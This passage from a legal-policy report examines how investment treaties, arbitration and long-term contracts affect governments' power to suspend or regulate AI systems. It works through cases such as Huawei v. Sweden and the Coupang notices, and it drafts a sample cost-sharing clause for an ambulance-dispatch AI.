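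The companies might also argue that a milder measure, such as requiring a person to approve every payment, would have been enough. The regulator could reply that approving payments does not prevent password theft. Since countries regulate the same AI systems differently, the companies could usually find a government with milder rules and ask why this one needed to go further. McLaughlin doubts that arbitrators are qualified to answer such questions without expert help.

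An expropriation claim would probably fail because the suspension is temporary. The S.D. Myers tribunal rejected one because it found that Canada had only delayed the company's opportunity, even though the closure lasted more than a year. However, the tribunal in *Wena Hotels v. Egypt* (2000) found that seizing two hotels for almost a year was an expropriation. Seizing a building is more serious than suspending software, but a short delay can do lasting damage to an AI business. If every customer switched to a rival agent during the nine months, the companies could argue that they had no business left to resume.

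### Exceptions for safety and security

If the suspension would otherwise breach the treaty, the state may be able to rely on an exception. McLaughlin finds the existing exceptions too narrow for AI policy. When he wrote, the vast majority of treaties had no exceptions. The exceptions that existed usually listed aims such as protecting life, health and public morals, and very few mentioned privacy. Most also require the measure to be "necessary", so the tribunal would again have to decide whether a milder measure would have worked.

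His criticism is most convincing for AI harms that do not threaten life or health. A flaw that lets someone steal company passwords through an AI agent does not fit easily into the usual lists of exceptions, whereas the same flaw in a hospital's agent would. But a state does not always need an exception, and several governments that defended health and environmental rules won because the tribunal found no breach.

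A state can also plead "necessity" under general international law, but only if its measure was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. Lightfoot and colleagues think technology regulators will rarely meet this test. In the example, the regulator could have blocked the agent's access to passwords and left the rest of the service running.

Governments often present AI risks as security risks, and two tribunals have disagreed about how much a security justification helps a state defend itself against a treaty claim. In 2005 Antrix, a company owned by the Indian state, agreed to lease satellite capacity to Devas, an Indian start-up with foreign shareholders. In 2011 the government had the agreement cancelled, saying it needed the radio spectrum for the armed forces and other public uses, such as the railways. Mauritian shareholders sued under India's treaty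 with Mauritius, and Deutsche Telekom sued under India's treaty with Germany.

India's treaty with Mauritius allows action "directed to" the protection of essential security interests. According to White & Case, the Devas tribunal concluded that security concerns had motivated 60% of India's cancellation of a satellite contract, and reduced the damages. India's treaty with Germany allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for those interests, and the Deutsche Telekom tribunal rejected India's security defence. The difference in wording probably explains much of the difference between the two rulings.

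If suspending the AI agent breached a treaty and cost the contractor $10 million, a tribunal that followed *Devas* and attributed 60% of the decision to security would award $4 million. One that followed *Deutsche Telekom* could award the full $10 million, because the government also had other motives.

Under a "self-judging" clause, the state decides what its security requires. The trade agreement between the United States and South Korea contains one, and a footnote requires the tribunal to accept the security defence whenever a state invokes it. Such a clause would protect a regulator that cannot reveal how an AI system helps attackers, but a government could also abuse it to exclude a foreign competitor. According to Wolters Kluwer, only a minority of treaties contain security clauses of any kind.

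### The argument that states must regulate

A state might go further and argue that international law obliged it to act. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious and possibly irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, and base their argument on the size of the possible harm.

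The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to settle the question in 1998, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. Even if states have a legal duty to take precautions, that duty does not require a particular rule. A government could try to fulfil it through licences, safety tests or a ban.

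A duty to regulate would not automatically cancel the state's obligations to investors. In *Suez and Vivendi v. Argentina* (2010), Argentina cited its people's right to water to defend its treatment of the company that supplied water to Buenos Aires. The tribunal answered that Argentina's human rights obligations and investment treaties were compatible and that it had to respect both. On that reasoning, a state might have to restrict a dangerous AI model and also compensate its owner.

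The duty would be more useful as evidence that the state had a genuine public purpose, much as the tobacco treaty was for Uruguay. It would add little in the AI agent case, since stolen passwords do not threaten human survival. It would matter more if the regulator had suspended a model because tests suggested the model could help someone create a pandemic.

### Measuring the loss

A company that proves a breach can claim only the loss the breach caused. Suppose the contractor normally earns $2 million a month in profit from the agent, so the nine-month suspension costs it $18 million. If the state was entitled to evaluate the agent, and a properly run evaluation would have taken four months, the unlawful delay lasted five months and cost $10 million. If there was also a 30% chance that the agent would have failed a fair evaluation and stayed off the market, the expected loss falls to $7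 million.

The data-centre owner would have to limit its loss by looking for other customers. If the agent's developer had been paying $6 million a month and other AI companies rented the same chips for $5 million, the owner would lose $1 million a month.

An online seller with a local subsidiary might satisfy the territorial requirement but earn most of its profit abroad, where it runs the model. Two tribunals treated a similar situation differently after Mexico taxed soft drinks sweetened with anything other than cane sugar. The tribunal in *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007) refused to compensate American companies for corn syrup that they would have made at home and exported. In *Cargill v. Mexico* (2009), the tribunal compensated the parent company for syrup it could not sell to its Mexican subsidiary. Suppose the seller's subsidiary earns $200,000 a month from local subscriptions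 and its parent earns $800,000 a month from running the model abroad. Compensation for five months of unlawful delay would be $1 million under the first approach and $5 million under the second.

Legal costs could use up much of these sums, and the evaluation would end years before the tribunal ruled. The money alone would therefore seldom justify a claim over a temporary suspension. A claim would be more likely over a permanent ban or a suspension that other countries were about to copy.

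### Demands for source code

A regulator can test many AI systems by giving them tasks and examining the results. For the AI agent, the regulator might also want to read the source code that controls access to passwords. International agreements can restrict demands for source code, either in their investment rules or in separate digital trade rules.

Some investment treaties prohibit "performance requirements", which are conditions that a state attaches to an investment, such as transferring technology to a local company. McLaughlin discusses the version in NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement. That version had one exception for courts, tribunals and competition authorities dealing with breaches of competition law, and another that let states require companies to use technology meeting general health, safety or environmental standards. Neither exception clearly covers a safety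 regulator that wants to read code.

Lightfoot and colleagues think that demanding access to an AI company's algorithm as a condition of approval might breach a prohibition of this kind, even if the regulator called it a transparency or cybersecurity measure. Their argument is stronger if the regulator hires a domestic AI company to inspect the code than if officials inspect it themselves and keep it secret, because in the second case no local business receives the technology. Most bilateral treaties do not prohibit performance requirements.

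Some digital-trade chapters limit when governments can demand source code. USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, bars its members from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for selling or using foreign software. But a regulator or court may require access for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, has no equivalent exception for regulators, but its ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It also lets governments require changes to code so that the software complies with their laws.

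Examining the suspended agent would fit the USMCA exception well, because the regulator is investigating a known flaw in one service. A law that made every developer hand over its code before launch would be harder to defend as a "specific" examination. Under CPTPP, the regulator might have to show that reading the code was necessary to protect life or health, or that another of the agreement's general exceptions applied.

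It is also unclear whether these rules cover a model's weights. The agreements do not mention weights, which are produced by training rather than written by programmers. For modern AI systems, the weights may be more useful to an auditor than the code.

Only governments can enforce the digital-trade chapters, so an AI company would have to persuade its home government to act. The American government has become less committed to such rules. In October 2023 it withdrew support for a source-code provision in negotiations at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted to leave room for domestic regulation. Source-code provisions are unlikely to prevent an audit of a particular system, but they could complicate a general duty to disclose code.

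### The nearest pending disputes

Of the four disputes closest to AI regulation, only Huawei's had become a filed treaty claim by spring 2026, according to White & Case.

| Dispute | Government's action | Status in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei and Sweden | Ban on its equipment in 5G mobile networks, 2020 | Claim filed in January 2022; pending |
| Hikvision and Canada | Order to cease operations, June 2025 | Treaty claim threatened; case in a Canadian court |
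| Wingtech and the Netherlands | Intervention in its chip company Nexperia, September 2025 | Notice of dispute |
| Coupang's investors and South Korea | Response to a data breach at the online retailer, 2025 | Notices of intent |

Sweden's telecoms regulator excluded Huawei after the security service warned about the risk from Chinese equipment. Huawei denies being a security risk. A Swedish appeals court upheld the ban (TelecomLead, *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*). Huawei is reportedly claiming more than $625 million in arbitration for unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation.

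Sweden asked the tribunal to decide some of its objections first, which might have ended the case early. The tribunal refused because the objections were intertwined with the merits, according to Law360's *ICSID Denies Sweden's Request To Bifurcate Huawei's 5G Ban Claim* (2023). ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records that the main hearing ended on 5 December 2024. The award could matter for AI because Sweden acted on what a foreign government might do with the equipment, and AI regulators also often have to act before any harm occurs.

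A Danish case shows that a company can recover money for a similar measure under national law. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered Denmark to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for the forced removal of Huawei equipment. The court decided that the removal went beyond ordinary regulation. TDC NET had been buying from Huawei since 2011, so the state was making it discard equipment it already owned. By analogy, a hospital forced to remove an AI system might have a better claim under national law than the system's foreign developer would have under a treaty.

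Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to close its Canadian business because Chinese law could oblige the company to assist China's security services. Hikvision may never get a hearing on the merits of a treaty claim, since the treaty between Canada and China excludes some national-security decisions about foreign investment from arbitration. The Dutch government intervened in Nexperia because it believed the Chinese owner, Wingtech, was improperly moving production assets, money and intellectual property abroad. Lightfoot and colleagues report that Wingtech's threatened claim is for $8 billion. Both disputes are about who controls a technology, whereas the suspended agent would be unsafe whoever owned it.

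The Coupang dispute is closer to AI safety because it began with a security failure. In January 2026 two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, notified South Korea that they intended to file claims. They alleged in their *KORUS Notice of Intent* (2026) that the government's attacks on the company were discriminatory, disproportionate and "pretextual". Three more shareholders followed on 12 February, according to Financial News' *Three More Coupang Shareholders File ISDS Notices of Intent* (2026).

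These notices are not yet claims. Asia Business Daily explains that investors must wait 90 days after giving notice before they can begin arbitration, so the first two notices could lead to arbitration in late April at the earliest. Some disputes end at this stage. Uber sent Colombia a notice in December 2019 after the authorities banned its app, but a Colombian court revoked the ban a few months later and no arbitration followed.

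Greenoaks and Altimeter also asked the US Trade Representative to investigate South Korea, which could lead to trade sanctions. The American government had 45 days to consider opening an investigation, half the waiting period for arbitration, according to Axios' *U.S. investors sue South Korea over Coupang "discrimination"* (2026). For a country that depends on exports to the United States, possible sanctions may be more worrying than an arbitration award several years later.

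Coupang itself did not give notice of a claim. A founder of Greenoaks sits on Coupang's board but says he brought the case independently of the company. Investors in an AI developer could bring a similar claim if a treaty covered them and a suspension reduced the value of their shares. The developer might prefer not to sue a government that buys its services, but it might not be able to stop its shareholders from doing so.

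## How to write long AI commitments that leave room for new safety rules

A government can settle many arguments about new safety rules before it signs a contract or treaty. A well-designed agreement makes new safety rules binding on the company immediately, even while the two sides argue about money. It still protects the company from a government that only wants a larger share of its earnings. Its design has also been used before, so others can learn from its faults.

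### Contract terms

The table applies these tests to six contract terms, which a government can combine.

| Term | Does a safety rule bind at once? | What still protects the company | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of safety law from stabilization | Yes | Promises about tax | A rail contract in Shemberg's sample |
| Separate treatment of general and targeted laws | Yes | Payment for targeted laws | British government service contracts |
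| Cost-sharing bands | Yes | The state's share of high costs | British privately financed hospitals and schools |
| Scheduled review | Not until the review | Its right to refuse changes | Infrastructure contracts, with mixed results |
| Suspension after a safety finding | Yes | Deadlines, written reasons and a hearing | Aviation, by law rather than contract |
| Shorter term for the model than for the building | At renewal | The full term for the building | British public-sector cloud contracts, which are short |

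Safety exclusions have the most support in international guidance. Under the United Nations' *Principles for Responsible Contracts* (2015), companies may seek protection against arbitrary or discriminatory changes in law, but clauses that freeze the law should not cover health, safety, labour or the environment. Nor should the state pay a penalty for a non-discriminatory safety law that reflects international standards or recognised good practice. Under the OECD's principles for durable extractive contracts (mining, oil and gas), investors should likewise expect good-faith changes in all non-fiscal law.

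IGF's *Evolving Standards on Stabilization* (2025), from an intergovernmental forum on mining, turns the OECD principles into model wording. In its "safe harbour" clause, the government promises not to treat the company arbitrarily or discriminate against it. Good-faith rules that match recognised international standards automatically satisfy that promise. The clause also preserves "other measures" in the public interest, so the first country to act on a newly discovered AI fault could still regulate, though without the automatic defence. This clause suits AI better than the BTC pipeline undertaking, which accepted domestic standards only if they were no stricter than international ones.

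The OECD and the IGF would let the company deduct the cost of compliance from its taxable profit. If a new rule cost $40 million and the tax rate were 25%, the company would save $10 million in tax, so the state would in effect pay a quarter of the cost. A company without taxable profits would save nothing at first. If the rule made the whole project unviable, the OECD principles would require the two sides to negotiate in good faith, but not to reach an agreement.

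The British government's Model Services Contract, its standard terms for large service purchases, separates general from specific changes in law. The supplier gets no price increase for a general change, which includes any change that would affect similar services it sells to other customers. It can get an increase for a change specific to the authority's business, unless the effect was reasonably foreseeable at signing. The supplier would therefore pay for tests required by a law covering all medical AI. This approach avoids an argument about the government's motives, but it works less well for a border-control system with only one possible customer, because an ordinary safety rule for that system would look like a specific change.

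Cost-sharing bands help a supplier that cannot raise its price. The UN guidance allows risk-sharing formulas, particularly for projects with fixed tariffs, as long as they do not undermine good-faith regulation. In Britain's older standard terms for privately financed buildings, the contractor paid a smaller share of the capital cost of general legal changes as that total cost rose. A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, a law firm's briefing, reports that private data-centre contracts are also becoming more detailed, and now specify how the parties will divide the cost of regulatory change and how they will approve budgets for the necessary work.

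Scheduled reviews let the parties update technical standards, but a supplier can also use them to demand a higher price, as infrastructure operators often did. The contract should therefore limit what a review can cover. It should also make clear that reviews supplement the duty to obey new law and do not replace it.

Aviation shows how a suspension right can work. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two fatal crashes, and the American regulator kept it grounded for 20 months. Airlines sought compensation mainly from Boeing, the company responsible for the design. An AI regulator needs the same power and should be able to use it before an accident happens.

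Commitments on buildings can run longer than commitments on AI models because buildings stay useful for longer. Britain's G-Cloud scheme for buying public-sector cloud services limits contracts to three years plus an optional fourth. A government could promise a data centre's owner stable property tax for twenty years and still renegotiate the contract for the AI service every three or four years.

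### A sample clause

Suppose a ministry wants an AI system to dispatch ambulances. The supplier builds a data centre for it and runs the service at a fixed price. The contract could contain this clause:

1. The supplier must obey every AI safety law and order from the day it takes effect. A dispute about cost does not postpone this duty.
2. If a law covers comparable systems from any supplier, the supplier pays the first $10 million of necessary costs in each service term. The ministry pays half of the next $20 million and 80% of anything above $30 million.
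3. If a law singles out this supplier and no difference in safety justifies doing so, the ministry pays all necessary costs.
4. An independent expert decides which costs were necessary.
5. The regulator may suspend the system on written evidence of serious danger. It must hear the supplier within 14 days. Within 90 days it must lift the suspension, set conditions or ban the system. If it misses that deadline, the ministry pays the supplier's running costs until it decides.
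6. Tax terms for the building last twenty years. Terms for the service last four years, and any renewal starts from the safety law then in force.

Parliament now requires an independent evaluation of every new version of any AI system that dispatches emergency vehicles. The rule takes effect at the start of a service term and costs the supplier $10 million a year, or $40 million over the term.

| Situation | Supplier pays ($ million) | Ministry pays ($ million) |
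|---|---|---|
| The law covers all suppliers | 22 | 18 |
| The same, but the expert accepts only 25 of the 40 as necessary | 32.5 | 7.5 |
| The same law arrives in the last year of the term, so only 10 falls within it | 10 | 0 |
| The law singles out this supplier without a safety reason | 0 | 40 |

In the first case, the supplier pays the first 10, half of the next 20 and a fifth of the last 10. In all four cases, the supplier must have each new version evaluated from the day the law takes effect. When the law takes effect late in the term, bidders for the next term can include the cost of later evaluations in their prices. The ministry may still pay for them, but competing suppliers have a reason to keep the cost down.

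The bands give the supplier little incentive to limit spending once costs pass $30 million, because it then saves only 20 cents of each dollar it avoids spending. The expert's check therefore matters. Counting costs across the whole term stops the government from splitting one expensive rule into several that each cost less than $10 million. On a strict reading of the UN guidance, the ministry should pay nothing if the rule reflects an international standard. A supplier that can spread the cost across many customers has little need for the bands.

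The deadline for suspensions is meant to avoid repeating Ontario's mistake of pausing wind projects and never finishing the research. The ministry would also need staff who can dispatch ambulances without the system, because otherwise its right to suspend the system would be of little use.

Few ministries have lawyers who could draft all this from scratch, so many will start from a published model. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that harmonises private law, and the International Chamber of Commerce issued draft model clauses for investment contracts in June 2026, and UNIDROIT planned to publish the final text at the end of the year. The draft (UNIDROIT, 2026) aims to protect investors about as well as investment treaties traditionally have, while giving both sides enforceable duties. IISD's *Anchoring Sustainable Development in the UNIDROIT–ICC Instrument on International Investment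 Contracts* (2026) objects that the draft brings open-ended treaty standards, including indirect expropriation, into contracts alongside stabilization clauses, and that many of the investor's sustainability duties are only aspirational. A country that leaves its investment treaties could restore much of the same investor protection by copying a model contract.

### Treaty terms

A treaty can exclude a whole subject from investor-state arbitration. The best-known example is the tobacco provision of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which negotiators finished in October 2015, before either Philip Morris case had ended. The provision, which survives in the successor agreement, CPTPP, lets a member state block investors' claims against its tobacco control measures, even after a company has filed one. It leaves the treaty's substantive promises in force, so another member state can still complain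 on its company's behalf.

An equivalent provision for AI would remove the threat of an investor's claim, but it would be harder to draft because tobacco control concerns one kind of product, whereas AI is becoming part of most industries. If the provision covered every "AI measure", a government could seize a data centre and block the owner's claim. A narrower provision might cover non-discriminatory rules on testing, monitoring, reporting and withdrawing AI systems.

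Treaties can also narrow what counts as unfair treatment. CETA lists the prohibited conduct, such as denial of justice, manifest arbitrariness and targeted discrimination. Under CETA, a change in law does not breach the treaty merely because it reduces the profit an investor expected. A company could still challenge a rule that officials designed to ruin it, but a general safety rule would be easier to defend.

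Limits on damages would make governments less afraid of losing a case. Treaties that address damages mostly rule out punitive damages or awards above the actual loss, but tribunals can still award large sums based on forecasts of lost profit. In *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019), the tribunal awarded about $6 billion over a mine that never operated, according to *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (Mehranvar, 2026), a policy paper that argues for abolishing such arbitration. The company had reportedly spent about $220 million.

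Capping compensation at the money spent would have reduced that award by more than 95%. But if the cap also applied to seizures, a government could take a successful project cheaply. Limiting the cap to good-faith regulation would avoid this, although the two sides would probably argue about whether a measure was good-faith regulation or a seizure.

Governments can also clarify an old treaty without renegotiating it. In 2001 the members of NAFTA issued a joint interpretation that tied fair and equitable treatment to the minimum standard in customary international law. Under NAFTA, such interpretations were binding on tribunals. Two governments could declare that a requirement to test AI models does not in itself breach their treaty. They would do better to agree on this before a dispute, when neither has a company to defend.

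### Leaving a treaty

Even after a state withdraws from an investment treaty, a sunset clause keeps protecting existing investments, usually for 10 to 20 years according to Mehranvar. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, and the protection lasts for 20 years after that.

Italy left that treaty in January 2016. The British oil company Rockhopper filed a claim the following year, after Italy refused it permission to produce oil near the Adriatic coast. A tribunal awarded Rockhopper about €190 million in 2022, but an ICSID committee annulled the award in 2025 for reasons unrelated to Italy's withdrawal. France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, and the United Kingdom and the European Union left in 2025. Energy investments made before the EU's withdrawal can therefore keep their protection against the EU until 2045.

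The Energy Charter Treaty could protect a power station built for a data centre but not the AI model the data centre runs. If a government gave notice in January 2027 that it was leaving the treaty, an existing power station would stay protected until January 2048. Under India's recent treaties with the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, protection would end in January 2033 after notice on the same date. Clifford Chance's *India's Foreign Investment Strategy* (2025) explains that those treaties require twelve months' notice and that protection lasts only five years after that. They also expire after ten years unless both governments agree in writing to renew them.

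For AI, the harder question would be what counts as an existing investment. A company that owned a data centre before the withdrawal might install new chips and models ten years later and claim protection for those too. A survival clause could prevent this by listing the protected assets or excluding later upgrades.

If both governments agree to end a treaty, they can also cancel its survival period. A government that withdraws on its own has to wait for that period to end. Most EU members cancelled the survival periods in a 2020 agreement that ended the investment treaties between them. Mehranvar recommends declaring the cancellation explicitly, because a tribunal might otherwise extend its jurisdiction.

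### The India-Israel treaty

The treaty between India and Israel, which entered into force on 4 July 2026, combines many of these terms. India had terminated the previous treaty in 2017. Officials expect the new one to support investment in AI and other sectors, according to ThePrint's *India-Israel investment pact comes into effect from today* (2026).

The India-Israel investment treaty replaces fair and equitable treatment with a closed list of prohibited conduct. Israeli law firm Gornitzky's *The New India-Israel Bilateral Investment Treaty Enters into Force* (2026) notes that the old standard arguably protected legitimate expectations, which the new list does not mention. The treaty also drops most-favoured-nation treatment and adds general exceptions, including one for public order. Investors keep other protections, including national treatment, free transfer of funds, and compensation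 for expropriation and measures with an equivalent effect, according to S. Horowitz's *Israel-India Bilateral Investment Agreement Enters Into Force*.

Claims will take years. Suppose India suspends an Israeli company's medical AI system on 1 March 2027, and the company learns of the suspension and its losses that day. The company must begin proceedings in India within one year and normally pursue them for three years. It must then give notice of a dispute and spend six months trying to settle. Even if it goes to court immediately, it cannot begin arbitration before September 2030. The deadline for beginning arbitration is March 2033. The suspension binds the company throughout. By 2030 the suspended system would probably be obsolete, so this procedure is much less useful to a model developer than to the owner of a building.

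The treaty protects investors less well from opportunism. The law firm WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026) reports that the treaty excludes taxation, government procurement, subsidies and local government measures, and links these exclusions to large claims against India, particularly over retroactive taxes. A data centre owner would therefore need a tax promise in its contract to guard against hold-up through a special tax.

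The security exception is self-judging, like the one in the US-South Korea trade agreement, and tribunals may not review a government's use of it. It therefore carries the same risk of abuse.

The treaty also bans outside funding of claims. WilmerHale found that investors used such funding in about 16% of ICSID cases registered between 2022 and 2025. The ban would affect a start-up more than a large AI developer that can pay its own lawyers.

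How strict the treaty looks depends on what it is compared with. Deccan Chronicle's *India-Israel BIT Comes Into Effect; Includes Portfolio Investments* (2026) notes that it is friendlier to investors than India's 2015 model treaty, which excluded portfolio investments such as small shareholdings and required five years of local proceedings. India is revising that model, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Israel treaty is too new for anyone to know how tribunals will read it.

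### Whether the wording changes how often investors sue

A 2025 statistical study compared the texts of 2,148 investment treaties with 1,060 claims that investors filed before 2020. It used a language model to turn each treaty's provisions on investor treatment, expropriation and arbitration procedure into lists of numbers, then measured how closely those provisions resembled the United States' 2012 model treaty. It also used existing data on whether each treaty contained particular exceptions and restrictions.

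The analysis covered 39,524 "treaty-years", each one treaty in one year between 1993 and 2019. The main model, a Poisson regression (a standard method for analyzing counts of events), adjusted for economic crises and earlier claims. Investors filed no claim in 98% of the treaty-years, so a second model allowed for treaties under which claims hardly ever arise.

Treaties with arbitration procedures similar to the American model attracted more claims. In the main statistical model, a 0.01 increase in similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with about 10% more claims. The association was weaker in the second statistical model and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Similar wording on investor treatment and expropriation was not consistently associated with more claims.

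Terms that governments add to protect regulation had inconsistent results. The table converts the coefficients into percentage differences in the expected number of claims.

| Treaty term | Main model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| General regulation is not expropriation | 85% fewer | 61% fewer |
| Time limit for filing a claim | 66% fewer | 83% fewer |
| Mention of health and the environment | 37% more | 71% fewer |
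| Mention of the right to regulate | 240% more | 285% more |
| Local remedies first | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Mentioning the right to regulate is associated with more than three times as many claims, probably because governments that expect claims add such language. The study acknowledges this problem of reverse causation. Its models also leave out how much investment each treaty covers. The Energy Charter Treaty and NAFTA together produced 260 claims by 2024, no doubt partly because they covered many countries or very large economies. If treaties between major investment partners also tend to use American-style procedures, the apparent effect of those procedures could partly reflect the amount of investment covered.

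In an earlier study from 2020, Tarald Berge, who also co-wrote the study of claims and environmental rules, reached a different conclusion about the main promises. Substantive obligations such as fair and equitable treatment predicted claims, while flexible or precise wording made no significant difference. Neither study gives a government much reason to think that a general statement about regulation will deter investors from filing claims. The evidence is better for a specific expropriation carve-out and a filing deadline, though it is only correlational.

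The number of claims is also an imperfect measure of safety. A carve-out might help governments win cases without reducing how often companies sue, and a broad treaty can deter a regulator even if nobody files a claim.

### Objections and replies

Investors can object that a safety exclusion allows disguised protectionism, since a government could write a test that only its domestic AI developer can pass and call it a safety rule. The sample clause reduces this risk by making the ministry pay when a law singles out the supplier without a safety reason. A test that looks general could still favour one company, so the contract should let an expert or tribunal examine how the regulator designed and applied it, rather than let the government alone decide what counts as safety. This leaves some legal uncertainty, but the supplier has to comply during the dispute.

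Weaker protection may also make projects more expensive. The OECD principles acknowledge that investors demand a higher return when they see more regulatory risk. Suppose a lender charges an extra half a percentage point on a $1 billion data-centre loan because the contract excludes safety law from stabilization. The company would pay an extra $5 million a year in interest, or $100 million over twenty years if it repays the loan at the end. If the state had instead promised to cover the cost of every new safety rule, and a $40 million rule came every five years, the state would pay $160 million over the same period. With only one such rule in twenty years, the broad promise would cost less in cash, although the company would have less reason to plan for safety.

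A government can reduce the extra interest without promising to pay for safety rules. The UN guidance says that companies often ask for stabilization mainly because they are concerned about tax, so a narrow tax promise may satisfy many of them. Investors can also buy political risk insurance. Mehranvar reports that the World Bank Group's insurer, MIGA, issued more than $8 billion in new guarantees in its 2024 financial year. MIGA's expropriation cover excludes good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation, much as a well-written contract does. Lenders to a project with a fixed price and no other revenue may still want the state to share the cost of safety rules.

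The argument against ending arbitration altogether is that investors would turn to their own governments for help. In 1902, British, German and Italian warships blockaded Venezuela, partly over unpaid debts to foreigners. Supporters of arbitration say it keeps such disputes out of politics. Mehranvar proposes that investors use national courts first, and that their home government be allowed to bring a claim only after direct expropriation without compensation or a severe denial of justice. The home government would then control the claim, and it may be more willing to help a large AI developer than a small one.

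Arbitration does not seem to stop diplomats from intervening in investment disputes, however. Geoffrey Gertz, Srividya Jandhyala and Lauge Poulsen studied American diplomatic cables about 219 investment disputes in 73 countries. They found in 2018 that the US government was as likely to intervene where investors could use arbitration as where they could not. Coupang's shareholders threatened South Korea with arbitration and asked for a trade investigation at the same time. A small country that ended arbitration would remove one threat to its AI safety rules but could still face trade sanctions.
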